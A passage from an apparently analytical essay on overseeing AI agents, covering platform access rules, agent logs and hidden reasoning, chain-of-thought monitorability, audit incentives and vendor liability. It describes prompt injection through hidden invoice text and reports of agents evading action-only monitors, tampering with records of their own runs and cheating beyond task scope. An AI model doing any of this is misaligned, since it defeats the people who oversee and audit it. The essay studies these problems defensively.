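| A rival can meet a named standard | None appears in the court's account | Yes for live search, no for a long-term index | Partly, through open protocols, but SAP decides which designs to endorse |
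| The platform gives reasons for a refusal | Yes, in court | General reasons for the rule | General reasons, and a promise to discuss each case |
| A rival can appeal to somebody else | Only to a court | No procedure in its notices | No outside body in its presentation |

By these signs, Amazon's block looks most like exclusion, and SAP's policy falls between exclusion and customer protection. SAP's case would be considerably stronger if outside agents could use MCP on the same terms as Joule.

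Whether a platform applies the same rule to its own agents doesn't settle whether the rule protects customers or revenue. A stricter rule for outsiders may be reasonable at Slack, which already holds its customers' messages, so its own search tool need not create a copy at another company. That reason is weaker for the ban on using messages in language models if Salesforce's own AI uses them that way. An equal rule can also favour the platform. If every agent must pass through SAP's gateway, SAP can observe how its rivals' agents work without those rivals learning anything about its own assistant, Joule.

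A platform can easily give a reason for refusing an outside agent, so the detail in that reason matters. A provider can work out what to fix from "412 requests after the user withdrew permission on March 3," but not from "security risk." If the details would help an attacker, the platform could show them to an independent reviewer instead.

Delay can also hurt either side. Nine months passed between Amazon's lawsuit and the August ruling, and a small company might run out of money in that time. But a platform under attack can't wait even a day for a hearing. Zhang and Xu would allow an emergency suspension with a time limit and recorded technical reasons, followed by a chance to fix the fault and appeal.

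ServiceNow and Workday, which sell software for running company operations and personnel, charge for access by outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play*. Workday's chief executive, Aneel Bhusri, said the charges had considerable financial upside. If a platform lifts a barrier once the customer pays, protecting customers was probably not the main reason for it, unless the fee covers real costs. If Calder's agent adds $20 a month to a platform's computing and monitoring bill and the platform charges $500, most of the fee is profit.

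These signs don't measure whether a block works. A company may write a rule purely to protect its sales and still stop a thief's software, while a dangerous agent may get through under a fair, open standard. To show whether its block works, a platform would have to publish fraud and outage figures for approved agents, blocked agents and people working by hand.

The rules can also keep out software that customers use for oversight. Suppose Calder ran its accounts on SAP and hired an independent company whose AI agent looks for suspicious payments. That agent would plan and execute a series of API calls, so it would need an SAP-approved route, just as a rival's purchasing agent would. Calder would then need SAP's permission to have someone else check what SAP's own agents had done.

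## Who holds the record of what an agent did and why?

Even if SAP let an independent company check its agents' payments at Calder, that company would still need records. Someone investigating the fake invoice would want to know what the purchasing agent did and why. Calder can probably find out most of what the agent did, but the company that supplies the AI model may hold the only readable copy of the best evidence about why.

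### Five kinds of evidence

An action log would show that the agent paid $48,000 at 10:14 on Thursday. The inputs are everything the model received, including the email, the invoice with its white text and Calder's standing instructions. Tool calls are the agent's requests to other programs and the replies. They would show, for example, that the agent tried to change the supplier's bank details before it paid.

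Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. If that text said "the document confirms that the new account is approved", the investigator would have a likely cause. An agent may also carry state from one step to the next, such as notes on which suppliers have changed banks. If it read the white text on Monday and paid on Thursday, Thursday's inputs might look normal, and only the state would link the payment to the white text.

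| Evidence | Who usually stores it | Can Calder read it? | Can Calder export it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | The agent platform, while the bank keeps its own record of payments | Usually, for a limited time | Usually, though sometimes at extra cost |
| Inputs | Calder's mail system has the email, and the platform may keep what the model received | Yes for the email, and for the rest if the platform captured it | Yes, if someone captured them |
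| Tool calls | The platform, and often the system that received the request | Usually | Usually |
| Reasoning | The model's vendor | Often only a summary | A summary, or an encrypted block |
| State between steps | The model's vendor, or Calder in encrypted form | Visible notes only | Yes, but another vendor can't use the encrypted part |

The price of a log can depend on whose agent it covers. Microsoft logs the use of its own Copilot automatically in its standard audit product, but it charges by usage for logs of other companies' AI applications and keeps those for 180 days. A customer that uses several vendors therefore pays more to see all its logs in one place.

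### Reasoning that customers pay for but cannot read

According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) on a single problem. The customer pays for these tokens at the same rate as visible output but never receives the text. If Calder's agent used 3,000 reasoning tokens per invoice, Calder would pay for 1.5 million a month and see only the token count and any summaries it requested.

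Other vendors show more. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance features in AI products, checked vendors' documentation in May 2026 and found that Anthropic offered the full text or a summary of its models' reasoning, although several of its newest models left out both by default. Google let customers view the model's thinking in one of its consoles. Mozilla.ai's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* (2026), however, states that none of the three companies gives developers the raw reasoning. The two accounts may describe different models or settings.

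A summary can leave out the one sentence that matters. "Checked the invoice and confirmed the supplier's details" would accurately summarize what Calder's agent did, but it would omit that the agent confirmed them using the invoice itself.

OpenAI can also return the reasoning as an encrypted block when the customer asks it not to store the conversation. The customer keeps the block and sends it back with the next request so the model can continue from where it stopped. Calder could therefore have the explanation for the fraud on its own server but be unable to read it.

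### What hidden state adds to the cost of leaving

Mozilla.ai sees these blocks as a new kind of lock-in. An agent that works for weeks builds up hidden reasoning, and a customer that switches vendors has to leave it behind. Mozilla.ai has an interest in this argument because it is building Otari, an open-source control plane that it presents as the remedy.

OpenAI's documentation confirms that the stored reasoning is opaque. It also describes compaction, which condenses a long conversation into a shorter item that carries key state and reasoning forward. OpenAI says this item, too, is not meant for people to read.

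According to the documentation, stored reasoning also works only within one family of models, a limit that Mozilla.ai does not mention. GPT-5.6 models can share it with each other but not with GPT-5.5. A customer that upgrades to a new family loses its hidden state even if it stays with OpenAI, so any customer with a long-running agent needs a way to restart it from readable notes. This limit suggests that the barrier is at least partly technical.

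Hidden state can greatly improve performance. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* (2026) describes tests on puzzle games whose rules an agent must work out for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent with the official test software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model scored 38.3 percent and produced about a sixth as much output.

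ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, found a similar gap with a newer model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7 percent when it could keep only visible notes and 99.9 percent with hidden state. It also worked more than three times as fast with hidden state.

These figures are closer to what a customer gives up by insisting on notes that people can read, and they do not measure the cost of leaving. A customer that moves to a rival with similar features loses its accumulated state once, then starts rebuilding it. For an agent that finishes each invoice in minutes, the loss may be close to nothing. If an agent has spent six months redesigning Calder's warehouse software, an engineer might need 40 hours to brief its replacement, which at $75 an hour comes to $3,000. That is much less than the $90,000 Calder would spend on leaving its oversight vendor.

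Switching vendors is harder if the customer has kept no other record. A developer on OpenAI's forum pointed out in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* that compaction locks a customer in if it discards the original conversation. Keeping the full conversation takes some storage, but a new model or an investigator can then work from it.

The effect on oversight worries me less in theory than in practice, since few customers will give up that much performance for readable notes.

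The visible notes can also be hard to follow. Astra wrote many of its notes in a private shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

### Why vendors keep reasoning to themselves

One commercial reason to hide the reasoning is that a rival could train its own model on it. The full text is more useful for training than the answer alone because it also shows how the model reached its conclusion. Calder has no plans to build a model, but a vendor can't easily give Calder the text and keep it from every customer that does. Retained state gives the vendor a second reason, since it makes staying with the vendor more attractive. Retained state would improve performance even if customers could read it, so the performance gain alone doesn't justify hiding it.

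There is also a safety argument for not showing customers a model's reasoning. OpenAI aims not to grade its models' reasoning during training, because it expects that enough of this pressure would make the reasoning less useful for spotting misbehaviour. It has accidentally broken this rule with several models, though it found no clear damage. If every customer could read the reasoning, a vendor would have a commercial motive to train it to look polite and sensible, and it might then reveal less about what the model was going to do.

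This is a fair reason not to show raw reasoning to every user. It is a much weaker reason to refuse an investigator who asks for the reasoning behind one $48,000 payment and agrees to keep it confidential. A few such requests a year would put little pressure on training and give a rival almost nothing to copy.

### What an investigator loses

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. A customer without access to the reasoning can watch only the actions and outputs.

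But the advantage is shrinking even for those who can read everything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. A model with this ability could make a fairly complicated decision and leave little text behind.

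Researchers at OpenAI, which makes Astra, expect models to keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better initial training improved the first ability, and later training could improve the second, though OpenAI calls both measures imperfect.

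These tests show what models can do, which may differ from what they do in ordinary use. AISI studied models' control over their written reasoning by giving them explicit instructions, and it has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

Even with these findings, a customer still needs the agent's reasoning as well as the action log. AISI also found that recent models got past a monitor that checked only their actions more often than earlier models did. An investigator therefore needs several kinds of evidence, stored where the agent can't change them. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs. Calder should store its log where the purchasing agent has no write permission.

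### Could the vendor do the watching instead?

A vendor might reply that customers don't need the reasoning because the vendor can monitor it for them. The vendor sees the full text, employs specialists and can learn from attacks on thousands of customers. OpenAI does use reasoning this way, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor it an important part of the company's safety strategy.

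But the vendor lacks some of what Calder knows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent makes 20 bad payments in a year. Twelve follow from planted instructions, and eight from supplier records that Calder's staff know are out of date. The vendor, which can read the agent's reasoning, catches nine of the first group and none of the second. Calder, without the reasoning, catches four of the first group and six of the second, or ten in all. If they watch separately and share what they find, they catch about 16, provided that one side's misses don't depend on the other's.

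Sharing is the difficult part, because if the vendor's filter caused the loss, the vendor would have to hand over evidence against itself. In Burnat and Davidson's model, it has good reason to keep such evidence scarce. The vendor may also have less to share than customers assume. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that reading the model's reasoning is a substantially less effective way to monitor Astra than it was for OpenAI's earlier model, Sol. If a customer has told OpenAI not to store its conversations, the only copy of the encrypted block may be with the customer, who cannot read it.

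A vendor could keep the raw text private and still publish how well its own monitoring works. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides such monitoring into five successive conditions, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. It proposes an indicator for each, so that readers can see which condition failed first. Such disclosures would help Calder choose between vendors, but they would not explain a particular payment.

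### The files missing from Copilot's log

A log that customers can read may also be missing evidence. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes used a file in an answer without recording that file in the audit log. He found the gap by chance while testing a product that relies on the log. A dishonest employee who knew about it could have read confidential files through Copilot without leaving the usual trace.

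Korman gives the timeline in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Copilot's behaviour had changed by July 10, and on August 2 Microsoft said a full fix would follow on August 17. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", but on August 14 it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. It explained that it issues a public vulnerability number when customers need to take action, but this fix would reach them automatically. Customers who learned of the gap did so from Korman's post or from press reports such as Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*.

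The gap may have been open for at least a year. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem in 2024.

Pistachio sells security products and benefits from the attention, and most details of the exchange with Microsoft come from Korman. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) independently tested the repair by repeating the kind of request that had caused the problem, and found that the log now named the files. The article also lists other sources of Copilot records, including copies of conversations in users' mailboxes, but does not test whether those would have filled the earlier gaps.

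Microsoft's policy makes sense for most software flaws, because the danger ends when the fix arrives, but fixing a logging flaw doesn't restore the missing entries. Suppose that in June 2025 Calder looked into a leak of salary data, found that only the head of personnel had opened the file, and closed the inquiry. A notice from Microsoft would have given Calder a reason to reopen the inquiry, but without one Calder would go on treating an incomplete log as proof.

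Most victims of the 2023 email intrusion lacked the useful log because they had not paid for it, whereas customers here had a log but could not know it was incomplete. By the measures used for Calder's controls, coverage had fallen below 100 percent, and only the vendor could tell everyone.

### Open formats for agent records

A shared format would make it easier to combine records from several vendors and to keep them after leaving a vendor. The leading attempt comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how software records its activity. Its conventions for generative AI give each piece of information a standard name. OpenObserve explains that without them, one engineer may call a field "model" and another "llm_model_name", and a single dashboard can't combine the two.

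The conventions cover the agent's name and identifier, the model it called, the tools it used and the number of tokens. Greptime (2026) describes how successive versions added details of tool calls, requests through MCP and the number of reasoning tokens. With records like these, Calder could follow one invoice from the mailbox to the payment system even if three vendors' products had handled it.

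Recording the content is optional. An early version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, let software record prompts and answers but required a way to turn this off, partly because users may type in private information. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* adds that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could harvest company secrets from a log that contained everything. These are good reasons for caution, but a record without content would show Calder that the agent had called the payment tool at 10:14 and would leave out the white text. Calder could keep the content in a separate store that only two or three people can open.

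No format can supply text that a vendor withholds. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of an open specification for sending requests to models, has a field for encrypted reasoning. Even if two vendors support the specification, one can't read reasoning that the other has encrypted.

The OpenTelemetry conventions are also unfinished. According to Wang (2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21. Wang recommends using them while keeping track of versions. It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted them. Greptime, OpenObserve and Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, publish guides to the conventions, but all three sell products for handling such records, and publishing a guide doesn't show that the conventions are widely used.

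A standard format doesn't make a record true, either. Lee (2026), in *Governance Is Getting Bundled Too. Your Evidence Shouldn’t Be*, warns that exporting an agent's own account to a file the customer owns does not independently verify it. Lee, a consultant developing a product in this area, advises taking each fact from the system that observed it, such as an approval from the system that recorded it. For payments, that system is the bank. If Calder compares the agent's log with its bank statement every month, a payment that appears only on the statement will show that the log is incomplete.

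## Can auditors, certificates and independent tests expose hollow controls?

Calder can check its agent's log against a bank statement, but it has no similar record for checking its vendor's filters. For those it relies on outsiders' work, such as an audit report, a certificate on the vendor's website or a published test. The vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor, and can pick a different one next year.

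Suppose an audit firm earns $5,000 a year from Calder's vendor and expects to keep the account for five more years. If an honest report would lose it the account, honesty costs the firm $25,000. Suppose also that a false report, if exposed, would cost the firm its licence, worth $200,000. If a second team rechecks one report in 100, the expected cost of lying is only $2,000. If it rechecks one in five, the expected cost is $40,000, and the honest report is the better business decision. If someone other than the vendor assigns the auditor, the vendor can't take the account away, so an honest report no longer costs the firm $25,000.

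### A trial with 473 polluting plants

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested changes like these in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. Even so, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper one would have cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study.

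The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put a random half under new rules for two years. Each plant in this group had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy, and the most accurate half of auditors earned 50 percent more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

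Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but rechecks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19 percent of the rechecked figures. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

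Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported compliance less often under the new ones. This makes it unlikely that the trial simply attracted more honest auditors.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new group than in the old one, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 percent cut. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the result comes from a few very dirty plants in the old group, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut back most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within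 the limits hardly changed.

The trial can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because every plant in the group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also expected the rules to depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win an auditor business even with rechecks.

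Honest reports had consequences in Gujarat, where the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial. Likewise, in Burnat and Davidson's model, an audit makes a vendor prevent more harm only if it leads to evidence that somebody acts on.

Pollution is easier to recheck than software because two teams can sample the same pipe and compare measurements. The nearest equivalent for a software filter would be to have a second team repeat a random fifth of the first team's attacks on the same version of the product.

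### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

Buyers can learn something from a certificate only if good products get it more often than bad ones. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether this was true of privacy seals, the badges that websites display to reassure visitors. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year.

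Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of members with the results of automated safety tests on about half a million popular websites. The tests included signing up for mailing lists to check for junk mail and installing programs to check for spyware. By this measure, 5.4 percent of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without it. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less if it had the seal.

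This is probably because dubious sites have more to gain from looking safe, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and it was paid only when it certified a site. Edelman found that none of the 3,416 complaints TRUSTe had received since January 2003 had led it to require a change at a member site.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair to TRUSTe, whose rules mainly covered privacy, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still keep the promises in its privacy policy. Edelman also sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the safety tests. But the result held after adjustments for a site's popularity and type, and among sites complex enough to have sign-up forms or downloads.

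TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the research appeared. It called its process rigorous and said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled, and the FTC (2015) barred it in a final order from misrepresenting how it certifies companies.

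BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, a network that handles complaints about companies, and examined them in more detail. Only three of its 287 sites in the data, about 1 percent, were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the difference from the average could be chance. The extra scrutiny produced a backlog, and BBBOnLine reported issuing only 631 certificates before it closed the privacy programme to new applicants. When websites can choose their certifier, they may pick a faster one over a more careful one.

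### What a SOC 2 report certifies

Business software's version of the seal is the SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's opinion on the controls a service company says it uses to protect data. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated over a period, such as three months. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The reports are voluntary, but large customers often won't buy without one.

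Suppose Calder's vendor promises to review every quarter who can change its filters. The auditor checks the records of those reviews and notes no exceptions. This check is useful because a former employee with access to the filters could do great damage. But the auditor does not test whether the filter catches an invoice with white text on a white page. A filter that catches 30 percent of such invoices can therefore get the same report as one that catches 95 percent. This helps explain why Staufer and colleagues found certificates for most AI agents but few safety test results.

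Buyers often investigate no further once a vendor hands over the report. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on".

### The accusations against Delve

Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for such audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, working with other Delve customers, accused Delve of faking the audits. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, relied mainly on a spreadsheet that had been open to the public and contained links to hundreds of clients' draft reports.

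Delve allegedly wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and had the audit firms sign them. DeepDelver claims that more than 99 percent of Delve's clients over six months went through one of two firms, Accorp or Gradient, and that both approved whatever Delve sent. SOC 2 rules require auditors to design their own tests and form their own opinions. If the allegations are true, nobody did the independent checking that customers thought they were paying for.

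The text of the reports is the strongest evidence. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports used nearly identical standard wording, down to the same grammatical errors. Shared templates and cloud services could explain that, but they less easily explain the auditors' conclusions. All 259 Type II reports stated that no security incident had occurred, in a sentence with the same missing word. DeepDelver adds that all 259 also reported no significant change among key staff. If a tenth of companies make such a change in any three months, which is a guess, the chance that none of the 259 did is 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion.

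Delve denied that anything was wrong with its clients' audits. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed the leak but told clients there was "no impact to the validity of your audit report", Inc. reported. DeepDelver also describes a call in which Delve told a client that the documents were only drafts, the kind of starting point that all such companies provide. DeepDelver compared several drafts with the final reports and says that the only difference was the auditor's digital signature. The same word is missing for 259 companies, which makes it hard to believe that an auditor checked everything and found nothing to correct, though that is possible in principle.

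None of this is an official finding. DeepDelver is anonymous and was an unhappy customer, and IANS Research was still calling the claims allegations at the end of March. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve has since left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, but the departure doesn't establish that any report was false. A court, a regulator or the bodies that license accountants would have to decide that.

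DeepDelver's account also explains why clients went along. Delve cut its asking price from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certificate and a security test included, after one client mentioned a competitor. The client then adopted policies that it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. Delve's software also gave the client a web page listing security measures before the client had done any of the work, and the page helped it close sales. If this is accurate, the client saved time and Delve won the contract, while the risk fell on the client's customers, who had no part in choosing the auditor.

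### A government review that could not say no

Under a scheme called FedRAMP, the US government reviews cloud services itself after a private assessor has done so. A product that passes can be sold across federal agencies. In 2026, ProPublica reported on how FedRAMP handled GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

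Microsoft chose and paid the assessors, as FedRAMP's rules allow. A former government reviewer told ProPublica that two of them, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they could not get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence what they would not put in an official report. This helped reviewers learn of problems, but it also suggests FedRAMP did not expect paid assessors to criticise their clients openly.

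Kratos, which formally recommended the product, "absolutely refutes" that it would approve something it could not fully vet. It says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them. Microsoft says it knows of no private warnings.

FedRAMP's own reviewers did push back. In 2020 they asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data as it moved between servers, and agreed to start with email alone. Team members said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. After three years, 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, the reviewers still did not have what they had asked for, and FedRAMP ended the process. A new team started again in 2024, got through two of the product's many services, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

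FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. One main reason was that several agencies already used the product. The rules let agencies adopt a service while it was under review, and the Justice Department had done so in 2020. Refusal would have left those agencies to replace the product or defend keeping it. Lock-in therefore constrained the reviewers as well as the customers, and every year of delay made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse.

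The Microsoft official in charge of the application said that the company could never satisfy the request because no standard existed for the diagrams. Microsoft later called the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the payment system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards. It said that an assessor with a concern should record it as a formal finding, and that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough.

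ProPublica's evidence shows that reviewers could not tell how safe GCC High was, not that it was unsafe. The agency's last point also assumes that someone else will judge this. Agencies often lack the staff to do so, and FedRAMP itself was down to about two dozen employees. In a follow-up article, ProPublica warned that the cuts matter more as agencies adopt AI tools that draw on large amounts of sensitive information.

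### Testing the AI instead of the paperwork

Some outsiders test the product by attacking it instead of reviewing its documents. This avoids the problem that held up FedRAMP, because a tester doesn't need a diagram to find out whether an agent obeys a false instruction.

In spring 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute invited the public to make AI agents misbehave, with $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, whose names the organisers hid during the contest, and succeeded 62,000 times, or in 3.4 percent of attempts. A low success rate per attempt can mislead a buyer because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about half the time. This calculation is only illustrative, since real attempts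 vary in skill and the models differed.

Participants were deliberately trying to break the models, so the 3.4 percent rate doesn't mean that an agent would mishandle 17 of Calder's 500 monthly invoices. As a security company, Gray Swan may also win business from alarming results.

A test of a particular model can still reveal a risk that a company-wide certificate can't. If Calder's vendor switches its agent to a cheaper model that obeys false instructions more often, the risk rises but the certificate stays valid.

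Agents can also misbehave when nobody attacks them, and counting such cases is difficult. In its evaluations, UK AISI counts a model as cheating if, without being prompted to cheat, it goes beyond the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Another AI model reads the full record of each run and labels it. The institute checked this monitor against examples that people had identified, but the monitor may still miss some cases, so the institute treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds. Any test that uses an automated judge has the same weakness, and a model that hides its cheating well could score better than one that cheats openly.

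### When vendors leave the test or buy the tester

Vendors can also weaken a public test by declining to take part. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, tests security products by imitating known hacking groups and publishes what each product detected. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks skipped its 2025 round for business security products. They said they wanted their engineers to work on products and customers' needs instead.

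That reason is plausible, because preparing for such a test can occupy skilled staff for weeks. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, customers might even gain from a withdrawal if those engineers had been tuning the product to the test. All three vendors had also advertised good results from earlier rounds, so it isn't obvious that they were hiding weak products. Either way, buyers lose the comparison, and they learn little from a vendor's absence if they can't tell whether it was busy or feared a poor result. Absences can also distort the published average. Suppose five products detect 95, 90, 85, 60 and 50 percent of attacks, an average of 76. If the two weakest drop out, the average rises to 90 although no product has improved.

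A platform vendor can also buy the company that makes the tests. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would acquire Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find weaknesses such as prompt injection. OpenAI wanted to build this testing into Frontier, its platform for companies' AI agents, and Promptfoo said its free, open-source version would continue.

More customers may test their agents if the tools come with the platform, which would improve safety. But Promptfoo's staff now work for OpenAI, whose models Promptfoo's customers want to test, so its checks of those models no longer count as an independent audit. Open code reduces the problem, since anyone can read the tests, run them on a rival's model or keep developing a separate copy. It helps less if the newest attacks appear only in the paid product, or if nobody outside OpenAI has time to maintain a separate copy.

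### The conditions that made checking work

| Case | Who chose and paid the checker? | Did the checker see enough? | Did anyone recheck? | Who received the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | It could, but probably skipped some readings | Very little | The regulator |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers assigned, a central fund paid | Yes | Yes, 20 percent of readings | The regulator |
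| TRUSTe seal | The website | Mostly the site's own account | Allegedly missed more than 1,000 times | The public, as a badge |
| Delve reports (alleged) | The client, through Delve | Allegedly did not look | Only former clients, after a leak | The client's customers |
| GCC High | Microsoft | No, according to reviewers | Yes, by FedRAMP | Federal agencies |

The evidence is strongest for changing how auditors are assigned and paid while also rechecking their work, because a randomised trial in Gujarat tested these measures together. Microsoft's GCC High shows that rechecks can fail when reviewers can't get the evidence. FedRAMP's reviewers did not depend on Microsoft for their pay, and they spotted the gaps in the evidence, but they could not fill them and did not think they could refuse authorisation. Assessors need the right to see the evidence, and a document still missing by a fixed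 date should count against the vendor. That date should fall before too many customers depend on the product.

The case for publishing audit results is weaker. Auditors in Gujarat reported to the regulator rather than the public, and plants still cut their pollution. But no regulator reads the audit of Calder's console and penalizes its vendor, so customers have to do that themselves, and they can only if they see the result. In the neighbouring state of Maharashtra, the regulator rates large plants from one to five stars and publishes the ratings. J-PAL reports early signs that plants with a public rating were more likely to receive a legal notice, so publication may also push a regulator to act.

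A similar system for oversight tools need not be expensive. Suppose 50 vendors each paid $40,000 a year into a common fund, for a total of $2 million. An independent body could assign auditors at random, pay $33,000 for each vendor's audit and spend another 20 percent of the audit costs on rechecks, for a total of $1.98 million. For a vendor with 1,000 customers, the $40,000 fee comes to $40 per customer a year, which is less than Calder pays for three months of one user's access at Microsoft's list price.

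Making the vendors join would be harder. A vendor whose customers can't easily leave risks little by staying out, and the vendor with the most neglected filters would be hurt most by joining. Gujarat solved this by making audits compulsory. Large software customers could refuse to sign new contracts without such an audit, but they would have to do so before moving their agents onto the vendor's platform.

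## Do vendors build better controls when they pay for failures?

A vendor with captive customers can refuse an independent audit at little risk. If it had to repay part of every loss its controls failed to prevent, neglect would cost it money even if its customers couldn't leave. In the earlier invented example, a control cost 30 to maintain, and neglecting it cost a vendor with highly locked-in customers only 12. If each customer who noticed a failure also received 60 in compensation, and customers noticed 30 percent of failures, neglect would cost another 0.3 × 60, or 18. The total would be 30, so the vendor would break even on maintaining the control.

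Payment cards offer a long record of what happens when the loss moves from one party to another.

### Cash machines in Britain and America

In the early 1990s, bank customers in the US and Britain complained of cash withdrawals they had not made. After Citibank lost a court case over a disputed withdrawal, US regulations required banks to refund the money unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks insisted that their systems were never at fault, so the customer had to be lying, mistaken or the victim of a friend or relative. The computer scientist Ross Anderson described the two approaches in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, drawing on interviews with former bank employees and criminals and on victims' statements.

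British banks nevertheless bought more security equipment. They kept PINs in hardware security modules, locked-down computers that prevent a bank's own programmers from seeing the numbers. Most US banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software, and in riskier cities they put cameras on cash machines to settle disputes. Anderson concluded in *Liability and Computer Security* that the British modules' real function was "due diligence rather than security", because a bank could point to them when it fought a customer's claim. If that is right, an expensive and technically sound device served mainly as a checkbox feature.

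Anderson reports in *Why Information Security is Hard* that US banks spent less and suffered much less fraud. The usual explanation is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that British bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. Banks that turned complaints away also had no central record in which to spot a pattern. Calder's vendor would have the same problem if its support desk blamed the clerk for every reported false payment.

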